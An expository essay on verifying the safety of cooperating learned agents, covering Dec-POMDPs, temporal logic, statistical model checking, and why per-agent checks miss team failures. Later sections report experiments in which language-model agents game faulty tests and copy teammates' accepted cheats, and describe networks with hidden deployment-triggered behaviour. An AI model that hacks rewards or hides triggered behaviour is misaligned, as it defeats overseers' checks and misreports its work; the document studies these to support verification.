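# Verifying the safety of learned multi-agent systems that cooperate

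## What does it mean to verify a team of learned agents?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically, usually with software, that a system meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers apply it to circuits, protocols and aircraft controllers, which follow rules that people wrote. An agent is a program that observes an environment it shares with others and chooses actions that affect it. Learned agents are harder to verify because training, rather than a programmer, determined which action follows each observation. Agents that train together often learn to coordinate in ways that no designer specified, which researchers call emergent cooperation. The question here is whether anyone can prove that such a team is safe.

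An example with two robots can introduce the vocabulary. Each robot has to cross into the other's room through a doorway that admits one at a time. Each has a forward camera and cannot see through the wall. The designers reward the robots jointly, giving them points once both have crossed and deducting a little for every time step and a lot for a collision. They don't specify who goes first. After enough simulated runs, the robots usually learn to coordinate. For example, one might pause at the threshold while the other goes through.

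### The team as a mathematical object

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to turn observations into actions. The two robots' policies together are the joint policy. Neither robot sees the whole situation, which is called partial observability. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines with nine components.

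| Symbol | Meaning | At the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | the set of agents | robot 1 and robot 2 |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | the possible states of the world, with a probability for each starting state | positions and speeds of both robots |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | advance, wait, back up |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | how the robots move, wheel slip included |
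| $R$ | the shared reward for a state and a joint action | +100 when both are through, −1 per step, −500 for a collision |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | what camera $i$ can show |
| $O$ | the probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the new state | camera noise and blind spots |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | the horizon, or number of steps before the run ends | 200 |
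| $\gamma$ | the discount on later rewards | 1, meaning no discount |

A policy generally takes in a history $h_i$, the list of what robot $i$ has done and seen so far, because a single camera frame may not show whether the other robot has already set off. It gives each action a probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The joint policy is the product $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where bold letters stand for the actions and histories of all agents. This product form restricts each robot's choice to depend only on its own history.

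That restriction makes the best joint policy extremely hard to find. A single controller that sees everything can compute its best policy in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Even with two actions and two possible observations per robot, a ten-step problem has $2^{2046}$ deterministic joint policies, roughly $10^{616}$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the extra difficulty of decentralisation to the lack of a common belief state, a shared estimate of the current state. A channel that made every observation public would remove that difficulty. These results concern finding the best joint policy, not checking a given one, but they explain why developers settle for approximate training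 and why the policies that reach a verifier come without a proof.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment by rewarding outcomes, usually with central training and separate execution. In the simulator, the training algorithm has access to both robots' histories and often to the true state. At run time, each robot has its own network and its own camera. One of the simplest methods, value decomposition, learns a score $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each robot so that the sum of the scores approximates the pair's expected future reward. After training, each robot takes its own highest-scoring action. The convention for yielding exists only in the combined behavior of the two networks, and neither robot contains the sum or an explicit record of the agreement.

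According to Amato, developers usually build teams of language-model agents without joint training, by taking pretrained models, writing a prompt for each and fixing the order of interaction by hand. Some researchers do train such teams on a shared reward, and they use the same formal model: the observation is the prompt, the action is the agent's complete response, and the horizon is the limit on turns. The formal model still fits in theory, but the observations and actions are now texts, and $T$ has to cover whatever the agents' tools do in response.

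### Safety, liveness and the formulas that state them

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The two basic kinds in formal methods are safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines it more exactly as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If the robots collide at step 57, for example, nothing they do afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. The doorway example needs both kinds of property, because two robots that never move satisfy any rule against collisions but never get through the door.

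(The technical sense of "safety" is wider than the everyday one in one respect. "Robot 1 never enters before robot 2" is a safety property whether or not anyone could get hurt.)

Some safety properties can be checked for one robot alone, and others only for a pair of robots. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists obstacle avoidance as local, because one robot's position is enough to check it. Keeping two robots apart is global, because it requires $\|p_1 - p_2\| > r_s$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the robots' positions and $r_s$ is a safe distance.

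Temporal logics turn such sentences into formulas. Linear temporal logic, LTL, adds to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time: $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step", $\Box$ for "always", $\Diamond$ for "at some point", and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until". With $\text{through}_i$ true once robot $i$ has crossed, the two requirements become

$$\Box\, \neg\text{collision} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond\,(\text{through}_1 \wedge \text{through}_2).$$

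A system satisfies an LTL formula when every possible run satisfies it. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this definition to teams of neural agents in a non-deterministic environment. Each state and joint action has a set of possible next states, without probabilities, and the formula must hold whichever one occurs.

For physical robots an absolute "never" is often simply false, since wheels slip and cameras fail. Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, puts a bound on a probability instead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, name it among the languages in which developers could write safety specifications. "The probability of ever colliding is at most 1%" and "with probability at least 99% both robots get through" become

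$$P_{\le 0.01}[\Diamond\,\text{collision}] \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\ge 0.99}[\Diamond\,(\text{through}_1 \wedge \text{through}_2)].$$

The change affects what counts as a refutation. A single collision disproves $\Box\,\neg\text{collision}$, but disproving the 1% bound requires a count over many runs or a calculation on a model.

All of these formulas describe runs of unlimited length. A bounded formula, such as $\Diamond^{\le 200}\,\text{collision}$ for "a collision within 200 steps", covers only the steps up to a fixed horizon. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the bounded case is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always returns a yes or a no, for teams whose networks and environment obey piecewise-linear constraints. This includes teams that use the common ReLU networks. The unbounded case is undecidable in general, although specific methods can settle some instances. Adding a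 deadline to a liveness property also makes it, strictly, a safety property. For example, if "both robots get through within 200 steps" is false, an observer can see at step 201 that it has failed.

### Four kinds of evidence

Testing means running the team, or attacking it, and looking for failures. Finding a failure is solid evidence that the team is unsafe, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have missed the situations that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users got around within a day of release despite months of evaluation.

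A statistical estimate starts from runs too, but with a guarantee about the error. In statistical model checking, software samples $k$ random runs from an executable model and computes an interval for, say, the probability of a collision within 200 steps. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call the procedure sound if the interval has width at most $2\varepsilon$ and contains the true value with probability at least $\gamma$, a confidence level (unrelated to the discount above) that is typically 95%. A classical bound gives a sufficient number of runs:

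$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \delta = 1 - \gamma.$$

Estimating a collision probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 1.84 million. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, needs far fewer runs when collisions are rare. If engineers fix the number of runs at 368 and see no collision, the 95% interval ends just below 1%. On the same data, the textbook Wald interval would shrink to zero, as if collisions were impossible. It is one of several methods that Budde and colleagues class as unsound, and they found such methods in many existing tools. Even a sound estimate describes only the source of the runs, so if they came from a simulator with idealized lighting, the 1% bound applies to that simulator.

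A proof about a model covers every run of a mathematical description of the robots and room, not just a sample of runs. Model checking, for instance, searches all the states the model can reach. The program that produces the proof is called a verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. A safety verifier must be sound, but designers often give up completeness for speed.

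A toy example from Hosseini and colleagues illustrates that trade-off. They take a small network with memory and ask whether its output is at most 2 after three steps. Their fast method, which carries upper and lower bounds forward from step to step, places the output between 0 and 3, so it cannot confirm the property. Their exact method, which gives the full set of constraints to a solver, proves it. The true output is 0 at every step, well below the limit, so the fast method fails only because its bounds are loose.

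A proof about the deployed system would have to cover the software and hardware that actually run. Even for a single network, verifiers normally analyse an idealised version that computes with real numbers, while the deployed one uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations affects the result. In double precision, for example, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such features of the deployment environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what those networks did once deployed. They built the networks as an attacker who knew the environment would, so we can infer little from them about how far an honestly trained robot strays from its idealised version. But the networks do show that a correct proof about the idealised version does not automatically carry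 over to the deployed one. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic with bounded rounding error as one way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network.

### From one step to a whole run

The most mature tools for learned policies check one decision at a time. A user specifies a region of inputs, such as camera images of the other robot in the doorway with some amount of noise, and the tool proves that the network never chooses "advance" for any input in that region. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification, and warn that a policy which is locally robust at every step can still violate safety over a long run, because errors accumulate. A policy's actions also affect which inputs it receives later. A robot that stops slightly too far forward each time may end up in a position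 that no one thought to include in the input region.

The arithmetic is unforgiving when the result for a single step is a probability. Suppose that at every step, given no collision so far, the chance of one is 0.1%. Over 200 steps the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

A chance that looks negligible per step becomes 18% per run. Staying within the 1% limit over 200 steps would require a chance per step of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

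An absolute result for one step can extend to runs of any length by means of an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no collisions, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the team never collides. Whether a step can lead out of the set depends on both the robots and the room, so checking the networks alone cannot rule it out.

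### Why a high reward is not evidence of safety

Training maximises average reward, which can be high even when a policy occasionally causes a disaster. With the rewards in the table, a careful joint policy that never collides and takes 40 steps earns 100 − 40 = 60. A hurried policy that takes 20 steps, with the same 0.1% risk per step, collides in about 2% of runs. It earns 80 in a run without a collision and −520 in a run with one, assuming that run also lasts 20 steps, for an average of 68. Training will therefore select the hurried policy, even though its collision rate is about twice the 1% limit.

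Doubling the penalty to 1,000 brings the hurried policy down to 58, below the careful one. But a slightly less reckless policy, equally fast and with collisions in 1.5% of runs, then averages 63.5, which is again above the careful one. A large enough penalty would settle this case, but nobody can tell from the reward alone whether the penalty was large enough. Tuning also doesn't remove every difference between rewards and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifications can include temporal-logic properties that reward functions typically cannot express. Some training methods add a separate limit on a cost such as collisions. As Amato points out, many of these bound the expected cost, so individual violations remain possible. Shields, by contrast, act at every step, removing or replacing unsafe actions before the robots carry them out.

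### What every guarantee depends on

Dalrymple and colleagues' account of guaranteed safety combines a specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Even with a sound verifier, a guarantee about a running team depends on the specification, the model, and whether the running system matches what the verifier checked.

A proof can be correct even when the specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, $\Box\,\neg\text{collision}$ requires that robots never collide, but it does not rule out a robot blocking a fire exit. A designer can probably list what matters for a doorway, but it is much less clear who could do so for a team with open-ended work. One long-standing answer is an organisational specification, in which designers impose roles, permissions and obligations on the agents.

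$T$ and $O$ come from the model of the world, whose errors compound just as collision risks do. In the simplest case, given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and we can be at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ confident that a policy proved safe over $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and $n$ at 200, even a perfect proof supports only about 82% confidence. Mechanics supplies a decent model for two robots on a flat floor. For systems that act in more complicated surroundings, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research aim and describes them as still challenging to construct.

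A proof may not hold for the deployed system if the check replaced any part of that system with something simpler. Rounding is a small example. A larger one is distillation, which trains a simple, readable model to imitate a neural policy. A proof about the readable model covers robots running the neural policy only where the model and the policy choose the same actions, or where someone has bounded the effect of their disagreements.

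## Why can a team be unsafe when every member passes its own check?

The cheapest way to verify a team is to verify its members one at a time. That too replaces the deployed system with something simpler, because no member will run alone. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-agent game that is about as small as a team can get and already shows what such a check misses. The agents each pick 0 or 1 at the same time, and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. The safe set is therefore

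$$\text{Safe} = \{(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (0,1)\}.$$

At the doorway, 1 would mean "advance" and 0 "wait". Advancing is safe for agent 1 if agent 2 waits and unsafe otherwise, so knowing every weight in agent 1's network isn't enough to tell whether it is safe to advance.

A cautious checker could permit only the choices that are safe whatever the other agent does. That leaves each agent with only 0, so the robots wait at the door forever, and it rules out (1,0), the pair with the highest team reward in the game. A lenient checker could permit any choice that is safe with at least one choice by the other agent, but then both agents may pick 1, which gives the unsafe pair (1,1). Separate permissions always allow every combination of the permitted choices, so if each agent may pick either number, all four pairs can happen, and only three are safe. To keep (1,0) while excluding (1,1), agent 2 must be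 prevented from picking 1. Adalat and colleagues do this with a contract, "agent 2 always picks 0", which they turn into limits on each agent's actions at run time. The safe set is symmetric, so it does not determine which agent should make the promise.

### When separate checks are enough

Agent-wise verification gives each agent $i$ its own requirement $\varphi_i$ and counts the team as safe if every agent meets its requirement. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses this definition in its verifier for networks with memory. The approach is practical because ten agents can be checked as ten small jobs that run in parallel.

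Whether the result tells us anything about the team's requirement $\Phi$ depends on an implication:

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi.$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is "no robot ever hits a wall" and $\varphi_i$ is "robot $i$ never hits a wall". The $\varphi_i$ together trivially imply $\Phi$, so separate checks suffice. If $\Phi$ is instead "no two robots ever collide", the same $\varphi_i$ do not imply it, because two robots can collide in the middle of the room without touching a wall.

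In addition to the implication, safety requires each $\varphi_i$ to hold while the other agents are running, because they influence what agent $i$ observes and where it ends up. A robot that never hits a wall in an empty room might hit one when it swerves around another robot. So the checker must either prove $\varphi_i$ for everything the teammates could do, or assume something about their behavior and prove that assumption too.

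It is sometimes impossible to prove an agent's action safe against everything its teammates could do. One of Adalat and colleagues' test environments is a warehouse with two robots, where an empty robot directly in front of one carrying a requested shelf must no longer be in front of it after the next step. Whether the empty robot gets out of the way depends on what both robots do in that step. In some reachable states, no action by the empty robot is safe against every action by the carrier, so a cautious agent-by-agent check would forbid all of its actions, including waiting. In three of their six environments, the chosen team requirement could not be split into separate permissions for each agent.

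Marzari and colleagues ask when verifying each agent separately guarantees that the team is safe, and leave the question open. Logically, the implication above answers it, provided each agent still meets its requirement when acting with the others. I think the hard part is finding suitable $\varphi_i$ for a convention that the agents learned in training and nobody wrote down. Marzari and colleagues also ask how to account for coordination that exists only in the agents' memories. At the doorway, robot 1 may wait because of something it saw ten steps ago, and a requirement stated in terms of the current camera image would not capture that.

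Probabilities bring a further complication, even when the requirements split perfectly. Marzari and Marchesini's certificate for a team is the violation rate of its worst agent. If ten agents each break their requirement in 1% of runs, independently of one another, the worst agent's rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

A team requirement that needs all ten agents to behave correctly is therefore violated at almost ten times the rate certified for each agent.

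The same gap appears in what agents are able to do, apart from what they choose to do. Suppose one office agent can read customers' card numbers and another can send e-mail outside the company. Neither can leak a card number alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves with a small counterexample that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. The counterexample has two capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a rule by which they jointly give a forbidden capability $f$. The sets $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are each safe, but their union is not. In this model, separate checks can fail only when some rule requires several capabilities at once. Spera found such rules in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools, though most of them were presumably harmless. If someone has listed the capabilities and rules correctly, a program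 can compute everything the combined set can reach, and its running time is linear in the size of the model.

### Emergence as a gap between two specifications

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain where the missing implication comes from. They write $\mathcal{F}$ for a specification that a policy either satisfies or doesn't, and call a property of the team emergent when

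$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

where $\pi$ is the joint policy. That covers pleasant surprises too, such as a team moving a box that no member could move alone. For the harmful kind they distinguish the true global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$, which is what the designer wants, from the local specifications $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N$, which the designer actually writes down as rewards and observations for each agent. Harmful emergence is behaviour that satisfies all the local specifications and violates the global one.

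On this account, a developer makes two approximations. Splitting $\mathcal{F}^*$ into local specifications introduces the first error, because people can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to but usually can't work backwards from a joint goal to the right individual actions. Training introduces the second, because each policy meets its local specification only most of the time. Better training reduces only the second error, so even policies that always met their local specifications would still show whatever emergence the split had built in.

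Altmann and colleagues demonstrate this in two grid worlds, each with two agents that move one cell at a time. Each step subtracts 1 point and each target adds 50. They tested planners that compute a short route and networks, trained by reinforcement learning, that observe only their own position and the nearest target. In both cases they prepared each agent without regard to the other, then ran the two together, much as a factory might combine robots from different vendors.

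In the coin world, the agents should collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. Heading for the nearest coin is sensible for an agent alone, but when two agents do it, it can leave one of them with no coins. Agent 1 starts at equal distances from a coin at the upper left and one at the lower right. If it heads for the lower right, agent 2 gets there first, because agent 2 started four steps nearer. Agent 1 then heads for the next coin, and the same thing happens again. In a run with five coins, agent 2 collected all of them in 20 steps and agent 1 collected none.

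The other world is almost the same as our doorway example. Two agents each have to reach a target in the opposite room, and both start equally far from the only opening. Each agent's shortest route is correct on its own, but when both agents follow theirs, they reach the opening at the same time and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

The remedies change the agents' rewards or observations. In the coin task, Altmann and colleagues reduced the planners' penalty for steps in one direction and penalized the trained agents for routes with another agent on them. Agent 1 then took the top two coins and agent 2 the other three. In the doorway task, they gave one trained agent a small detour whenever the distances were equal. The agents no longer met at the opening, and both reached their targets in 13 steps on average, though only six of the ten training attempts converged. The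 planners needed their step penalties distorted by hand and took 16.8 steps.

These are toy cases, and neither involves anything dangerous. The blocked door is a liveness failure, or a missed deadline if we count the 30 steps, and the coin chase is only wasteful. They are good evidence of the mechanism but weak evidence of how often it causes harm. The researchers also designed the remedies after seeing the failures, and a designer who hasn't seen a failure doesn't know which local specification to change. On further coin layouts, the remedies saved at least four steps on average, but the researchers note that the coin remedy can fail when two routes cross only just before the target.

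### The size of the joint state space

If separate checks can miss the problem, why not check the whole team at once? The obstacle is the number of joint states. One agent on a floor of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Ten agents have

$$100^{10} = 10^{20}$$

joint positions. A program that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. Checking the ten agents separately would involve 1,000 positions. Forbidding two agents to share a cell barely helps, since about $6.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements remain.

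If each of ten agents can move in four directions or wait, the team has $5^{10}$ joint actions, almost ten million, in every joint state. When agents have memory, the state includes its contents as well as their positions. One bit of memory per agent multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and a network with memory stores far more than one bit. Marzari and colleagues name this exponential growth and the need for memory among the main obstacles to verifying learned teams.

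A brute-force check would have to cover all $10^{20}$ arrangements, but structure can greatly reduce that number. If the ten robots are interchangeable, with identical policies and goals, it doesn't matter which robot stands where, and about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ arrangements remain. The same program would check those in five hours. Teams don't have this symmetry if training has given the robots different roles.

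Another shortcut is to check the agents in pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs with 10,000 joint positions each, or 450,000 in all, which is easy to check. But this may not prove even a rule that only concerns pairs, such as "no two robots collide", because a robot that backs away from one robot can back into another. Other rules concern three or more agents, so every pair can pass while the team is unsafe. For example, a lift may carry two robots safely but fail under three.

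### Language-model agents in company

In the cases so far, each agent behaved as expected from its own check, and the problem came from combining them. In teams of language-model agents, however, agents can follow a rule when alone and break it in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence of this, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

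Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating, and 7% of agents working alone did it.

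Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that worked for three rounds and shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by the automatic tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a line, given only to the teams, stating that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Being in a team had little to do with it: when agents working alone got the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. In later rounds, however, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

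The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. These were live teams, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, in which case agents facing them would both cheat more and have more cheating teammates. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the file's contents. In one of them, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for most of the work, and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

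Checking each submission didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Team size alone did not explain the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty file. Cheating also did not spread on every task, as all 3,055 agents followed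 the rule on the networks' second problem.

If every agent obeys the requirement "do not cheat", the team does too. The solo check fails here for the other reason given earlier, that it didn't cover the inputs teammates create. The models' weights were the same throughout. A proof covering every possible content of the shared file would have exposed the problem one agent at a time, but a test of agents working alone never includes a teammate's cheat that was accepted.

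All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The strength of the effect is harder to judge outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour spreading across a swarm of agents through a message board, but adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have needed little influence from others to cheat.

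Testing a group instead of an individual helps only if the group is the right size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that when language models play a simple coordination game, interaction can amplify the individual models' biases, override them or create new ones, and that the outcome changes non-linearly with the number of players. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As groups got larger, this tendency stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. The paper concludes that large groups are probably at least as easy to push into a bad consensus as the groups of 50 it studied most closely.

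## Does knowing why cooperation emerged show that it will stay safe?

Even a test on a group of the right size shows only what the agents did in that test. Some researchers therefore look for an explanation of origin, an account of why training produced cooperation. If developers knew what made two robots learn to yield to each other at the doorway, they might be able to argue that the robots will go on yielding. (An account of what the trained networks compute is a different thing, and could be right whatever their history.)

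Most explanations of why cooperation emerges concern agents with separate rewards. Agents that share a reward have an obvious reason to help each other, but it is harder to explain why agents that each maximise their own reward would cooperate. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma.

### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. A player who defects alone gets $T$ and leaves the other with $S$, where $T > R > P > S$. (This $T$ and $R$ are unrelated to those of the Dec-POMDP.) Common values are $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

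Repeating the game allows for retaliation. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Let $\gamma$ be the discount on later rewards, which can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. A player who keeps cooperating earns

$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

A player who defects now gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, because defecting is the best reply to permanent defection. Cooperating is at least as good when

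$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is $2/4 = 0.5$. Cooperating is worth more than defecting when $\gamma$ is 0.6 (7.5 versus 6.5), but less when $\gamma$ is 0.4 (5 versus about 5.67).

Players must be more patient for a milder punishment to sustain cooperation. Under win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, a player cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. A single defection is therefore punished by one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) gives the condition for Pavlov to sustain cooperation as $\gamma > (T-R)/(R-P)$. With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, this becomes $\gamma > 1$, which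 no discount factor satisfies. Pavlov therefore can't sustain cooperation with these payoffs, although grim trigger can.

### How varied partners led to cooperation

These thresholds describe what would be in the players' interest, not how a neural network learns to play that way. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) traced the learning process in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used games of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for which the grim-trigger threshold is again 0.5. Each learning agent was a small recurrent network, a type of sequence model, that takes in the whole game so far before each move. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy picked at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous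 round. The learning agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that treats the other agents as part of the environment. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they developed, the network also predicts how the game will continue and shifts towards moves with better predicted outcomes. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both methods, over ten random seeds.

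Their explanation starts from the variety of partners. No single way of playing does well against every fixed strategy, so an agent does better if it works out its partner's habits during the game. When Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against the random strategies, it learned to do this, finding the best reply to each test opponent within a single game while its weights stayed fixed.

An agent that adapts is open to extortion, in which an opponent makes cooperation the agent's best reply while defecting often enough to take the larger share. To test this, Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort. Under A2C it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation yields. Under PPI it earned about 0.9, which was still more than the frozen agent earned.

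They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training reinforced the change, from one game to the next. In the full set-up, the same agents face both random strategies, which keep them adaptive and therefore open to extortion, and other learning agents, which try to extort them. Partway through training, the agents tried extortion early in a game and cooperated more later.

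Two ablations, experiments that each remove one ingredient, support this account. In one, the agents were told their partner's identity at the start of each game, as either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a flag for a learning agent, so they had nothing to infer. In the other, each agent trained only against another learner. Both ended in mutual defection.

That is good evidence about what caused cooperation in this game, though some questions remain. For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing the games used to pretrain the network, so that ablation changed two things at once. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting A2C agents against each other, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later collapsed into defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. Cooperation was also conditional, since partway through training,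 agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not reward it.

### When learning holds on to cooperation

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when learning agents stay cooperative. They consider rules whose prescribed action, when all agents follow the rule, has a strictly higher discounted return than any alternative in every situation. They prove that learning converges to such a rule if it starts close enough to it and the learning rates are small. The result covers actor-critic methods and Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation.

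Their main example is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses $c$ and the other player gains $b$. Here $T = b$, $R = b-c$ and $P = 0$, so the grim-trigger threshold derived above is $c/b$, and the learning dynamics give the same threshold. They also find similar conditions for other mechanisms, all for agents that rarely explore (try an action at random).

| What sustains cooperation | Condition | Example |
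|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | $\gamma > c/b$ | $b=5$, $c=1$: $\gamma > 0.2$ |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | $\gamma > c/(b-c)$ | same payoffs: $\gamma > 0.25$ |
| Reputation, visible with probability $q$ | $\gamma q > c/b$ | same payoffs, $q = 0.9$: $\gamma > 0.22$ |
| An environment that defection degrades, cutting the benefit from $b_A$ to $b_B$ | $\gamma > c/(b_A - b_B)$ | $b_A=5$, $b_B=2$, $c=1$: $\gamma > 0.33$ |
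| The same in groups of $k$, where contributions grow by a factor $r_A$ or, once degraded, $r_B$ | $k < r_A + \gamma(r_A - r_B)$, with $\gamma(r_A - r_B) \ge 1$ | $r_A=2.8$, $r_B=1.2$, $\gamma=0.999$: at most 4 agents |

The reputation condition assumes that agents already refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation.

If exploration rises so that each agent acts at random in a tenth of rounds, with $b=5$ and $c=1$, grim trigger is stable under their formulas only for $\gamma$ between about 0.23 and 0.89. Above that range, agents weight future rewards so heavily that they gain by trying to restart cooperation after an accident, so they abandon the permanent retaliation that grim trigger depends on. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from accidents by itself and has no upper limit on $\gamma$, though its lower limit rises to about 0.32.

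All of these conditions are local. Permanent defection is also stable in the repeated game, at every discount factor, so learning doesn't systematically move an agent away from defection if it starts nearby. In simulations by Geng and colleagues that began with defection, agents escaped because each update used a finite batch of experience, which made the updates noisy. This noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a related game with two stable outcomes, large batches left the agents stuck in defection.

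### From an equilibrium to a trained team

An explanation of why cooperation emerged would guarantee that it stays safe if four things were true: a cooperative equilibrium exists, training reaches it, the deployed networks follow it in every state they can reach, and following it is safe. The threshold calculations address only the first.

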